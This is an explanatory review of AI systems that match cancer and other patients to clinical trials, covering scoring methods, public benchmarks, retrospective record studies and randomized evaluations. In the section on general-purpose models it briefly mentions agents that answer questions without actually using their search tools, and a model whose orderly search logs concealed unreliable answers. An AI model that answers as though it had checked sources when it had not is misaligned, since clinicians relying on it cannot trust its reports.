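TrialGPT then compares the patient with each eligibility criterion of the shortlisted trials. For each criterion, the model writes a short explanation, lists the relevant sentences in the summary, and assigns a label. The labels for inclusion criteria are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Exclusion criteria have a corresponding set of labels. Many trials have several arms or cohorts with different requirements, so a patient may be eligible for one but not another. *SatIR* (2026) describes another matching system, which judges eligibility separately for each relevant cohort.

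Finally, TrialGPT combines the labels into one number:

trial score = share of inclusion criteria met − 1 if any inclusion criterion fails − 1 if any exclusion criterion applies + relevance + eligibility

The last two terms are the model's own overall ratings. Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and eligibility runs from minus the relevance to plus the relevance. Two invented trials show how this works for the Cleveland patient:

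- She meets eight of trial A's ten inclusion criteria and the other two are unknown. Relevance is 0.9 and eligibility 0.7, so the score is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4.
- She meets all ten of trial B's inclusion criteria, but the trial excludes people with brain tumours. Relevance is 0.9 and eligibility −0.8, so the score is 1.0 − 1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

Trial A ranks far above trial B, which is the right order.

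### When the record is silent

Patient summaries leave out much of the information needed to check trial eligibility. The Cleveland patient's summary may not give her kidney function or the date of her last brain radiation. A pipeline that treats a missing fact as a failed requirement would exclude many trials she could join, while one that assumes she meets the requirement would list many she could not.

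In TrialGPT's formula, a criterion labeled "not enough information" brings no penalty but lowers the share of criteria met. The Kentucky system has a separate verdict, "Need More Information", and suggests tests that could determine whether the patient qualifies. It has another verdict for patients who might qualify later.

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that emails the trial's investigator to request missing facts, reads the reply and classifies the patient again. If no reply comes within 24 hours, it sends a second email, and after 48 hours it refers the case for manual review. In a test with six ambiguous cases, the replies settled four, and the other two replies contained nothing useful.

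Kern tested the classifier on 90 invented patients with pancreatic cancer, using seven criteria, and it was right every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because language models wrote the patients from the same seven criteria that Kern had used to write the rules, and Kern confirmed the answers. The perfect score also came after a correction. At first, the classifier disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the cases written by the Grok model, because the rules recognized "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern presents the study as a proof of concept.

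### The older public test sets

Matching systems usually report scores on three public collections of patient cases. The 2016 collection from SIGIR, a professional group for search research, has 58 usable patients. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs contests for search systems, released collections of 75 patients in 2021 and 50 in 2022. All 183 patients are short descriptions of invented or idealized cases. Human assessors made about 75,000 judgements of whether a trial suited a patient.

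The TREC labels divide trials into those the patient could join, those for the right disease that exclude the patient, and irrelevant ones. The SIGIR labels describe how likely the assessor would be to refer the patient to the trial, which is a looser standard. Assessors judged only the trials that some search system had already found, so a new system gets no credit for a good trial that the others missed. The labels also don't account for where a trial takes place or whether it is still recruiting, so a closed trial in another country could count as a perfect match.

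The hard part of trial matching is separating eligible patients from excluded ones. In *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026), the best version of a locally run scoring model was right on 81.8% of 6,975 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2022, all of them involving trials for a relevant condition. Always answering "eligible" would score 56.5%. The model scores each pair without writing any text, in about 0.18 seconds on one graphics processor, so it could score 950 trials in under three minutes. A version of the same underlying model that the team trained to write out its verdict scored 79.9%.

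Even a perfect matcher would probably score below 100%, because some of the test's answers are wrong. Assessors marked 82 pairs eligible even though the patient's age or sex was outside the trial's limits. Ibrahim and colleagues also sent repeated requests to a commercial scoring service, which returned a different response for 1,384 of 2,638 pairs. A different response may not change the verdict, but it makes the result harder for a hospital to reproduce.

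In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) rated trial matching as the best-supported use of AI in running trials, but graded the evidence only "moderate" because most of it is retrospective or simulated.

### What TrialGPT scored in 2024

Jin and colleagues had three physicians check TrialGPT's labels for 1,015 eligibility criteria, taken from 105 patient-trial pairs. The labels matched the physicians' consensus 87.3% of the time, while each physician alone matched it between 88.7% and 90.0% of the time. The physicians had an advantage because the consensus was their own, so the model's result is impressive for its date. The 87.3% is for individual criteria, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution against reading it as accuracy on whole trials.

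The team examined 26 judgements that the physicians had marked as plainly incorrect. In eight, the model missed an inference that the summary supported. Seven came from overlapping label definitions, and four from missing medical knowledge, such as not recognizing two terms as synonyms.

In a small user study of screening speed, two doctors screened six patient cases, adapted from real referral requests, for six cancer trials. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor had TrialGPT's analysis and the other did not. The analysis cut screening time by 42.6%, from roughly a minute per decision to a little over half a minute. Accuracy was 97.2% with TrialGPT and 91.7% without, a difference of two pairs that could easily be chance. Both doctors co-wrote the paper. The timing also excluded reading the patient's notes, so the percentage of time saved on a whole case would be smaller.

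### Compounding error

If a model judges each of a trial's 20 criteria correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of judging all 20 correctly. At TrialGPT's accuracy of 87.3% per criterion, the chance would be about 7%.

But errors are not independent, because one fact often decides several criteria. A model that overlooks the Cleveland patient's earlier MET inhibitor will probably misjudge the criteria on previous treatment, drug resistance and the required gap since the last dose. Among 100 trials with 20 criteria each, a 3% error rate produces 60 errors. Those errors would affect about 46 trials if they were independent, but at most 20 if they came in groups of three within the same trial.

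Many errors also leave the eligibility verdict unchanged. On exclusion criteria, TrialGPT mostly confused "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", and none of these labels rules a patient out. A patient who truly fails one criterion is also ineligible however the model judges the others.

The remaining errors fall unevenly on patients. Take a strict system that rejects a patient for any failed criterion and makes independent errors 3% of the time:

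- A patient who meets all 20 criteria is wrongly rejected if the model gets any one of them wrong. The chance is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.
- A patient who fails exactly one criterion is wrongly accepted only if the model misses that failure and makes no other error. The chance is 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹, or 1.7%.

Strict rules would therefore prevent most unsuitable referrals to trial sites but hide many suitable trials from patients. Ranking hides fewer of them, because when the system wrongly judges that a patient fails a criterion, the trial moves down the list instead of being removed. It may still drop too far for the oncologist to see.

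*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) measured how often errors in translating trial criteria into logical formulas matter for a matcher called VERDICT. Language models translated 94.3% of the criteria fully correctly. At that rate, if each trial had 20 criteria and errors were independent, 69% of trials would contain at least one faulty translation. But in a comparison of 363 of VERDICT's verdicts with the official TREC 2021 answers, faulty translation explained only 10 wrong verdicts.

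VERDICT disagreed with the official answer in 59 of the 363 cases. In 31 of these, the patient's record lacked a fact, and VERDICT and the assessors made different assumptions about it. Another 14 occurred because the TREC labels were looser than the trial's written criteria. Better reading by the model would not fix the disagreements over missing information, which make up just over half of the total.

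### Reasons that a clinician can check

A matcher may give a good explanation for its verdict even if that explanation didn't determine the verdict. Suppose a system rejects the Cleveland patient and gives her untreated brain tumours as the reason. If that reason determined the verdict, the verdict should change when her record is edited to show that radiation has controlled the tumours, provided nothing else rules her out.

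VERDICT ran this test on several matchers. Language models rewrote each patient's record to remove the stated obstacles, and the matcher then judged the patient again. The best of the ordinary language-model matchers changed its verdict in 65.0% of cases, TrialGPT in 61.1%, and the worst matcher in 26.6%. Some of the failures come from flawed rewrites, since a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80% valid. Even allowing for that, the worst matcher's explanations are a poor guide to what would make a patient eligible.

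VERDICT avoids the problem by using language models only to translate the trial's criteria and the patient's facts into logic. A separate program called a solver then works out the verdict. When a fact is missing, the system applies a written policy, such as assuming that a patient doesn't have a condition if her record doesn't mention it. It reports each assumption to the clinician, along with the smallest set of changes that would reverse the verdict. For the Cleveland patient, the report might show that she qualifies if her kidney function is above the trial's limit, which her oncologist could quickly look up.

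The solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the formulas, but it can't detect a formula that misstates the protocol. Running on GPT-5-mini, VERDICT agreed with the official TREC 2021 labels 83.8% of the time. One clinician compared its explanations with those of two other matchers, without knowing which was which. VERDICT's explanations won 24 of 32 comparisons, tied five and lost three. One clinician's preferences are weak evidence, though they are consistent with the results of the record-changing test.

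### From eligible to recommended

A trial is eligible if the patient meets its criteria, and recommended if a clinician would also advise her to consider it. A clinician might not recommend an eligible trial because it tests a scan instead of a treatment, or because it offers a weaker drug than one she could get from her own hospital. The older test sets measure only eligibility.

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, a version of TrialGPT redesigned to predict recommendations. Its inputs are the patient's record or summary, a list of trials that the clinic considers realistic, and a matching policy. The policy sets out the clinic's priorities, such as preferring treatment trials to registries or favoring trials aimed at a particular mutation. It can move a trial up or down the list but can't override the trial's own criteria.

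If the list has more than 1,500 trials, the system first shortlists them by keyword and meaning, as the original did. Otherwise it assesses every trial. In place of separate labels for each criterion, the model reads all of a trial's criteria together and produces one assessment, which has several parts:

- reasons the patient appears to qualify and reasons she does not
- important information that is missing
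- a fit score from 0 to 100
- a confidence estimate from 0 to 1

A fit score above 90 makes a trial "Highly Recommended", 80 to 90 makes it a "Possible Match", and anything lower is a "Low Fit". Missing information that a clinic could usually obtain during screening lowers the confidence instead of the fit. Confidence affects the ranking only when two trials have the same fit score. For trials with several cohorts, the model checks whether the patient fits any of them.

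Fang and colleagues tested whether the fit and confidence scores behaved as designed. They took pairings that clinicians had recommended and had a language model change one fact in the patient's record, such as turning a required mutation from positive to negative. The fit score fell sharply for all eight kinds of change. Deleting facts that a trial depended on lowered the confidence score much more than deleting irrelevant ones.

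Judging all the criteria at once made the system about three times as fast as the original on the public test sets, and its rankings improved by 4.5% to 10.2%, depending on the measure. It also shortened the explanation the doctor gets, from an entry for every criterion to a list of main reasons. This makes it harder to notice when the model has overlooked a criterion, such as the rule on brain tumours.

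### Hit rate at K and NIH-TrialBench

A busy oncologist needs a short list with something useful on it. The hit rate at K measures this directly:

hit rate at K = patients with at least one suitable trial among the first K suggestions / all patients

Suppose the first suitable trial is in position 1 for one patient, position 4 for a second and position 12 for a third, and a fourth patient has none. The hit rate is 25% at K = 1 and 50% at both K = 5 and K = 10. A list with one suitable trial in ten counts the same as a list with ten, and missing a suitable trial doesn't lower the score if the system found another. Studies define "suitable" differently, so their hit rates may not be comparable.

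*Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to compare the original TrialGPT with a keyword search of ClinicalTrials.gov. The 50 patients came from 25 recent case reports and 25 Reddit posts. For 80% of the case reports, TrialGPT's first ten suggestions included a trial likely to benefit the patient, compared with 48% for keyword search. The paper reports inconsistent results for the Reddit posts, with keyword search slightly ahead in one place and TrialGPT ahead by 68% to 52% in another.

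Across all 50 patients, 75.7% of TrialGPT's suggestions and 29.7% of the keyword results were trials the patient was eligible for. Two patients got no keyword results. The comparison favoured TrialGPT because the keyword searches used only the registry's field for medical conditions and could not account for mutations or past treatment. A trained coordinator would search better. Two researchers on the developers' team, neither with a medical degree, judged eligibility, and one mainly checked the other's work.

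NIH-TrialBench, which Fang and colleagues released with TrialGPT 2.0, is a harder test. Twenty-four investigators at 11 NIH institutes and centers invented 126 patients, each to fit a particular trial at the NIH's research hospital. A system has to find that trial among 1,373. The cases cover cancer and many other diseases, and the patient descriptions average 116 words.

TrialGPT 2.0 put the target trial in its first ten suggestions for 70% of patients, compared with 54% for the original TrialGPT, 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini-3.5 Flash with extended thinking. These are averages over the 11 institutes and centers, each counted equally regardless of how many patients it contributed.

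Clinicians also reviewed up to ten of TrialGPT 2.0's "Highly Recommended" trials for each patient. They would recommend the first trial for 63% of patients and at least one of the ten for 95%. The 95% is higher than the earlier 70% because other trials often suited the patient as well as the target trial did. Patients were eligible for about 92% of the first-ranked trials, so for nearly 30% of patients, the first choice was a trial they could join but the clinician would not recommend. TrialGPT 2.0 narrows the gap between eligible and recommended trials but does not close it. The next two sections cover its results on real notes and in a tumour board.

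The test is easier than real matching in one respect. An investigator who invents a patient to fit a trial tends to mention the facts the trial requires, such as the mutation and the number of earlier treatments. Real records are longer and often omit those facts.

### General-purpose models and agents that search for trials

Fang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Gemini on NIH-TrialBench through the ordinary web apps, which patients' families can also use. They ran the tests on 22 and 23 May 2026, starting a new chat for each patient. They told the models to search the NIH hospital's online list of studies and return ten registration numbers. Both models could look trials up, but they may not have done so every time, since Jeong found agents answering questions without using their tools.

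TrialGPT 2.0 had a large advantage because the team gave it all 1,373 trials and it scored every one. The chatbots had to find trials through a website, and the scores don't distinguish between failing to find the target trial and finding it but ranking it badly. TrialGPT 2.0 also ran on GPT-4.1, an older model than either competitor, so its lead probably came from the full list and the fixed procedure, not from a better language model. If so, giving a general-purpose model the same list might close much of the gap.

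Fang and colleagues also did not test the tools most likely to do well, including both products' deep research modes, models released after May, and medical answer engines. Gemini-3.5 Flash is a fast, cheaper type of model, so its 21% is a poor guide to how well Google's best model could do. The 43% and 21% results are a baseline for ordinary chat in spring 2026.

ClinAgent (Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) works more like a research agent. A clinician or researcher asks a question in plain language, and the agent chooses among a registry search, a PubMed search and a tool that analyses the trial records it has fetched. It might compare the doses in several trials of one drug. It answers questions about trials but does not match trials to a patient's record.

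Vaccarella and colleagues tested the system with three model set-ups. All answers were relevant to the question with Gemini 3.0 Flash, compared with 94% and 88% with the two versions of DeepSeek V3.2. This measure ignores whether the answers were correct. Experts also rated the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini scored 0.65 for factuality. DeepSeek in its slower reasoning mode made the best plans, scoring 0.97 for successful and non-redundant steps, but it scored only 0.28 for factuality, so a clinician could not have recognized an unreliable answer from an orderly search log.

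## Trial matching on the records of past patients

Hospital records are messier than the descriptions of invented patients in the test sets. Doctors in several departments write them for colleagues over years, and the detail that determines eligibility may appear in one line of an old letter or not at all. Several teams have therefore run matchers on real patients' records after the doctors had made their decisions, and compared the results with clinicians' readings of the same records. These retrospective studies are fairly cheap and put no patient at risk.

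### Pancreatic cancer patients in Nancy

Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, reviewed past tumour board reports from a French cancer centre. Their study, PANCR-AI, covers 85 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer whom the board discussed between 2018 and 2023. For each patient, the team listed the trials open at the time of the meeting, with a median of four per patient. The lists included 12 different trials and gave 341 patient-trial pairs.

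Two oncologists who had not treated the patients judged every pair, criterion by criterion, from the board's written report. They did not see each other's answers, and their agreement was high (κ = 0.83). A third oncologist settled disagreements. The oncologists found 180 pairs eligible and 161 ineligible. Three general-purpose models then received the same reports, criteria and instructions.

| Model | Eligible pairs found (sensitivity) | Ineligible pairs rejected (specificity) |
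|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 151 of 180 (83.9%) | 148 of 161 (91.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 of 180 (83.3%) | 149 of 161 (92.6%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 166 of 180 (92.2%) | 149 of 161 (92.6%) |

The paper's table seems to swap the headings for missed and wrongly accepted pairs, since its percentages match its counts only if the headings are switched. The counts above are labeled to match the percentages.

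Mistral-7B, by far the smallest of the three, did best. Claessens and colleagues suggest that it handles French better because it was trained on more French text. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a model small enough to run inside a hospital could do this job.

Two choices made the matching easier. The team dropped criteria that could not be assessed from the reports, such as those on biological samples, life expectancy and contraception. For one trial, TEDOPaM, that left four inclusion criteria, 31% of the original list. When a report gave no information or contradictory information on a remaining criterion, the oncologists and the models had to count it in the patient's favour. "Eligible" therefore means that nothing in the report ruled the patient out. This rule is sensible for a first pass if somebody then checks the matches.

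The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on long criteria than on short ones. They were also poor at deciding whether an old illness still mattered or a recent one had resolved, which many exclusion criteria depend on.

The oncologists spent 44.7 hours on the screening, and the models took 2.5 to 3.2 hours. The oncologists' total seems to include both readings of each pair, so one doctor working alone might need about half that time.

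### When few patients qualify

More than half of the patient-trial pairs in Nancy were eligible, which makes any screening tool look better. Krückel, Fasching and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, used a more typical mix. They took all 124 cases registered for a breast tumour board in Erlangen, Germany, in January 2024, including some benign findings, and wrote six fictitious trial protocols with five criteria each. Only 20 of the 744 pairs were eligible.

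The team gave the protocols and case summaries to ChatGPT-4.0, a general-purpose chatbot. It found seven of the 20 eligible pairs and proposed 79 ineligible ones, so about 92% of its suggestions were wrong. Its specificity was still fairly high, between 83% and 96% depending on the trial.

A much better model would also struggle with this mix. If Mistral-7B's rates from Nancy held in Erlangen:

- eligible pairs found = 0.922 × 20 = 18
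- ineligible pairs wrongly accepted = 0.074 × 724 = 54
- precision = 18 / (18 + 54) = 25%

In Nancy, the same rates gave a precision of 93%. A hospital that runs a matcher on every patient in a clinic should expect a precision closer to the Erlangen figure, so a coordinator would have to sort through three wrong suggestions for each correct one.

ChatGPT-4.0 is long out of date, but the doctors' results in the same study are still informative. Two specialists and two junior doctors judged the cases from the same simplified forms, which gave age only as under 55 or not. The best doctor found six of the eight patients eligible for one trial, and no doctor found more than three of the five eligible for another. Yet together, the four doctors missed only one of the 19 patients who qualified for a trial. They mostly missed different people, so a tumour board benefits from pooling its members'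 judgement.

### From one patient to a list of trials

The Nancy and Erlangen studies tested verdicts on short, fixed sets of trials. An oncologist matching one patient usually starts from a longer list and wants to find the best few. Fang and colleagues tested their matching pipeline, TrialGPT 2.0, on 288 past cases from five places that differ widely in how much they write down and how many trials they consider.

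| Source of the notes | Cases | Average words per case | Trials on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the NIH patient recruitment office | 19 | 22 | 1,373 |
| Cholangiocarcinoma Foundation, a patient group for bile duct cancer | 10 | 33 | 649 |
| University of Illinois tumour board | 15 | 194 | 1,871 |
| Radiation oncology at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system | 144 | 987 | 17 |
| National Cancer Institute (NCI) | 100 | 325 | 9 |

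In the first four groups (188 cases), clinicians reviewed up to ten of the trials that the system had rated "Highly Recommended" for each patient. They would have recommended the top trial in 88% of cases and at least one of the ten in 91%. Most lists were far shorter than ten, so clinicians reviewed only 440 patient-trial pairs, or 2.3 per patient. The share of cases with at least one trial they would have recommended stopped rising after the third suggestion.

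Pittsburgh supplied 144 of the 188 cases, and its list had only 17 trials. The pooled 91% means about 171 successes, so the system could have succeeded for as few as 27 of the other 44 patients (61%), if it succeeded for every Pittsburgh patient, or for all 44, if its rate in Pittsburgh was about 88%. The Cleveland patient, who could travel to many trial sites, has more in common with these 44 than with the Pittsburgh patients.

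Clinicians labelled only the trials that the system ranked highest. For an Illinois patient, that left more than 1,860 trials unchecked, and a better match could have been among them, so Fang and colleagues warn against reading the hit rate as recall. Each site's matching policy also drew on its clinicians' feedback about other cases, so a hospital that installed the system without that tuning might do worse at first.

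In *TrialMatchAI*, Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source matching pipeline that a hospital can run on its own computers. They tested it on patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute whose molecular tumour board, a group that interprets the genetic tests on a tumour, had already assigned them to trials, so the answer key did not depend on the system's own suggestions. From a pool of 217 trials, the pipeline ranked one that the board had chosen in the first five for 85% of patients, in the first ten for 88% and in the first 20 for 92%.

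Those patients were a small and favourable selection, 52 out of 947. Patients qualified only if at least 75% of their available information matched criteria in the trial that the board had chosen. This was a practical requirement, because the research data set lacked details that the board had used, such as organ function. But it kept the patients whose data best matched the board's choice, so 92% is probably well above what an ordinary clinic would get.

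A smaller check on the same system is more relevant to someone like the Cleveland patient, whose options depend on a mutation. Experts reviewed 100 biomarker criteria, such as a required mutation, that TrialMatchAI had marked as met, and judged 91 of those decisions correct. The check did not cover biomarkers that the system had overlooked. *Nature Communications* published the work in March 2026. Nakken says in Oslo University Hospital's *AI-powered system matches cancer patients to clinical trials* that the system must be tested on larger and more varied groups of patients before routine use.

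### From one trial to a list of patients

Research coordinators often start with a trial and search the hospital's records for patients to fill it. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted the original TrialGPT for this at UT Health San Antonio. They replaced its commercial model with Mistral-7B, which ran on the hospital's own hardware so that no record left the hospital, and had the pipeline score the doctor's note from each visit.

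One study tested a trial-matching system on a single trial, for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and on all 149 patients whom one specialist had seen in a year. Two reviewers judged each patient's eligibility, and the specialist, who was also the trial's principal investigator, settled disagreements. Eleven patients were eligible. The system flagged 12 patients, nine of them correctly, for a sensitivity of 82% and a precision of 75%.

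For comparison with ordinary practice, a trial screener reviewed 55 of the patients by hand. The screener picked out five, four of whom were eligible, and missed the other seven eligible patients. The system's own scores had determined which 55 patients were reviewed, which could have excluded eligible patients with very low scores, but all 11 eligible patients were among the 55. The small number of eligible patients is a bigger problem, because it leaves the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity wide enough to overlap, at 52% to 95% for the system and 15% to 65% for the screener. Syed and colleagues think human screeners tend to leave out borderline patients because they are short of time and unsure.

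The system's mistakes would be familiar to a trial coordinator. Two of the three patients it wrongly flagged had Lewy body disease, a different dementia that also causes hallucinations. The third had a recent heart problem that the protocol excluded for safety. The two eligible patients it missed both scored about 1.7, just under the cut-off of 2. A lower cut-off would have caught them, but the system would have to be tested on new patients to find out how many more it would wrongly flag.

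Automated screening could cut the human work from roughly 50 hours to about eight. A coordinator took about 20 minutes to screen each of the 149 patients. Setting up the automated run took about four hours, and reviewing the 12 flagged patients by hand would take another four.

### Clinicians working with the software

Hospitals are unlikely to let a matcher decide alone, so how well clinicians perform with its help matters more than how well it performs by itself. Fang and colleagues tested this on the 100 NCI cases. The NCI list had only nine trials, so clinicians could judge all 900 case-trial pairs.

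Two clinicians each reviewed all 900 patient-trial pairs. One had TrialGPT 2.0's assessments for the first 50 patients but not the other 50, and the other clinician did the reverse. With this design, neither an easy batch of patients nor a fast reviewer could produce the result. The team compared the clinicians' labels with consensus labels, which were "Highly Recommended" for 118 pairs, "Possible Match" for 59 and "Low Fit" for 723.

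| Who judged | Agreement with consensus | Bottom-category trials labelled top | Top-category trials labelled bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinician without it | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinician with it | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

The system's 89.0% agreement with the consensus was only 8.7 percentage points above the 80.3% that a program would have reached by labelling every trial "Low Fit". In the ambiguous middle category, the system matched only 27 of the 59 labels.

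The system's help did not change the clinicians' overall agreement, but it did change the kind of mistakes they made. With its help, they recommended clearly unsuitable trials in one case instead of 14, and dismissed four good trials instead of two. Those numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but the increase in wrongly dismissed trials deserves watching, because a patient never learns about those trials, whereas formal screening would normally catch an unsuitable referral.

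For each pair, the team collected one label from a clinician who never saw the system's output, one from the reviewer with help and one from the reviewer without it. If all three agreed, that label became the consensus, and otherwise a fourth clinician decided. The reviewers were therefore scored partly against their own labels, which raises both of their scores relative to the software's. NCI clinicians marked trials as eligible, possibly eligible later or definitely ineligible, and the team converted these labels into the system's three categories. The labels record only eligibility, so the experiment does not show whether the clinicians would have recommended the trials.

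Average decision time fell from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient, or from about 14 to 6.5 seconds per trial. These times exclude reading the patient's notes. If reading took five minutes either way, the total time would fall from about 430 to 358 seconds, a saving of 17% instead of the reported 55%.

### A randomized comparison of chart reviewers

A randomized study in *Nature Communications*, co-led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh of Emory University, tested whether AI helps research staff read whole charts. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026), an audit of the evidence for AI in clinical trials, gives the main result. On records from 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, staff with AI help were accurate on 76.1% of the chart items that bear on eligibility, compared with 71.5% for staff without it (p = 0.002), a gain of about one correct item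 in every 22.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, the university's own account, reports that the software alone was less accurate than the staff. The software helped most with tumour biomarkers and cancer stage, where manual reviewers make many errors, but it did not significantly shorten the reviews.

The reviewers in this study had to read the records as well as decide, so the lack of a time saving is a useful check on the NCI figure. The study's early results did show faster review. Beaney, who interviewed the chief executive of the software's maker, Mendel.ai, for *Clinical Trials Arena*, reported median times of 34.1 minutes per chart with the software and 43.9 without. Mendel.ai paid for the study, though Winship Cancer Institute says the company had no part in its design or analysis.

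Parikh estimates that the gain in accuracy could mean 10 to 20 more patients screened each week at a busy cancer centre. Saram Consulting objects that this number does not appear in the paper. The estimate is best treated as a guess about what would happen in a clinic, because the study used records that the team had collected in advance. The study was randomized, so it is the strongest evidence that software improves chart review, though the improvement is modest. Current models might do better, since the early results date from 2024.

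### Human labels and tidy records

Staff without AI got more than a quarter of the items in that study wrong. Every study of past records depends on similar human judgements for its answer key, usually with a second reader and someone to break ties. The two research coordinators in the randomized comparison agreed with each other only 86% of the time before it began, according to the study's abstract. If 5% of the labels in a key are wrong, a perfect matcher will score 95%, and that five-point loss is as large as the gap between TrialGPT 2.0 and the NCI clinicians.

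Rechecking the reference standard helps, but it can still miss errors. In Erlangen, two physicians rechecked every case where ChatGPT or one of the doctors had disagreed with the standard. This would not have caught an error that ChatGPT, the doctors and the standard all shared.

These weaknesses carry over to pooled figures. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports that AI tools had a sensitivity of 0.80 for identifying eligibility criteria in patients' records. According to Saram Consulting, the same analysis found a sensitivity of 0.92 for classifying patients as eligible or not and 0.70 for finding groups of suitable patients, so a single average would hide large differences between tasks.

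The records in these studies are also better than those a clinic works with. Claessens and colleagues left out 46 of their 141 patients because the tumour board reports lacked the necessary information. The lists of trials were unusually reliable too, because the researchers fixed them in advance. In daily use, a matcher that relies on a public registry may suggest trials that have stopped recruiting. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Why AI-powered trial matching alone will not fix oncology trial recruitment* notes that registry updates often appear several weeks late and that entries seldom show which cohorts still have places.

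None of the matchers' suggestions led to a referral or an enrolment, because the decisions had already been made. Thirty of the 85 patients in Nancy had joined a trial without AI. Some of the other 55 may have missed an open trial because nobody noticed it, while others may have been too ill, refused, or been advised against it by their doctor. Yaacov, Levi and Peled, who run trials and build matching software at a Jerusalem cancer centre, argue in *From matching to facilitation* (2026) that identifying an eligible patient is only the first stage. A doctor must then raise the trial, the patient must consent, and the visits and travel must be manageable. Running a matcher on the Nancy records can show how many trials those 55 patients might have entered, but not how many of the patients would have agreed to join.

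## Trial matching in live clinics and randomized trials

Live studies can show whether matching software gets more patients into trials. Many trials fail for lack of patients. In research cited by Fang and colleagues, 22.7% of interventional cancer trials ended early, and 34.5% of those, or about one in 13 of all the trials, did so because of poor recruitment. All the systems in this section are purpose-built matching tools, not deep research agents.

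### A randomized trial in heart failure

The strongest evidence comes from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system where researchers built a pipeline called RECTIFIER. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to find relevant passages in a patient's record and judge whether the patient meets a trial's main criteria. The researchers tested it while recruiting for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme to get heart failure patients onto the best available treatment, and published the results in *JAMA* in February 2025.

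Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a study that randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening. In the AI group, the AI tool RECTIFIER checked records for symptoms, chronic diseases, medications and other criteria, and staff then quickly reviewed the charts of patients it had judged eligible. In the manual group, staff read the charts themselves. After a set period, patient navigators phoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the size of each group.

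| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was how quickly staff determined that patients were eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning roughly that staff identified eligible patients in the AI group 1.78 times as fast. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

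Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of eligible patients. If 20.4% is right, the manual group had about 456 eligible patients, of whom staff found 284. Staff may have run out of time before reaching the others or rejected some by mistake, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations. The quick review in the AI group may also have let through patients who did not qualify, but that seems less likely because a similar share of the patients judged eligible in each group went on to enrol.

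The enrolment result is based on only 54 enrolled patients. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.05 to 3.2 for the ratio between the groups, so RECTIFIER probably increased enrolment, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 5% increase to roughly a tripling. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, says that AI could almost halve the time needed to fill a trial, which fits the middle of that range. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients who enrolled through each method, but with so few enrolments they could have detected only very large differences.

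In an earlier study by the same team, using past records, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 90.1% for manual review, and a specificity of 93.9%, against 83.6% (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026, *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*). For every 100 eligible patients, the software missed about eight and the staff about ten. For every 100 ineligible patients, the software wrongly accepted about six and the staff about 16. In the randomized trial, staff checked the patients RECTIFIER accepted, so they could catch false matches. The hospital's account describes no such check on the patients RECTIFIER rejected.

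RECTIFIER cost an average of 11 cents per patient in the earlier study, compared with an estimated $34.75 for ordinary screening in a phase 3 trial. This comparison probably overstates the savings, because the 11 cents seems to cover only the software, not the staff who review its matches.

Unlu and the two senior authors, Samuel Aronson and Alexander Blood, hold equity in the company AIwithCare. Random assignment and blinded navigators protect the enrolment result from any bias this might cause. The eligibility count is less protected, because the staff who confirmed RECTIFIER's choices were almost certainly not blinded to them.

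### Six months in a tumour board

RECTIFIER searched for patients for one trial, whereas the Cleveland oncologist wants a list of trials for one patient. The best live test of that task took place at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, where the precision oncology tumour board used TrialGPT 2.0 alongside its normal routine from February to July 2026. Fang and colleagues' retrospective study also included past cases from the centre.

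Clinical reviewers looked for trials in their usual way. TrialGPT 2.0 worked from the same case summaries, which averaged 168 words, and searched a list of 1,871 trials that the team updated weekly. The board then reviewed both sets of suggestions together and chose its final recommendations.

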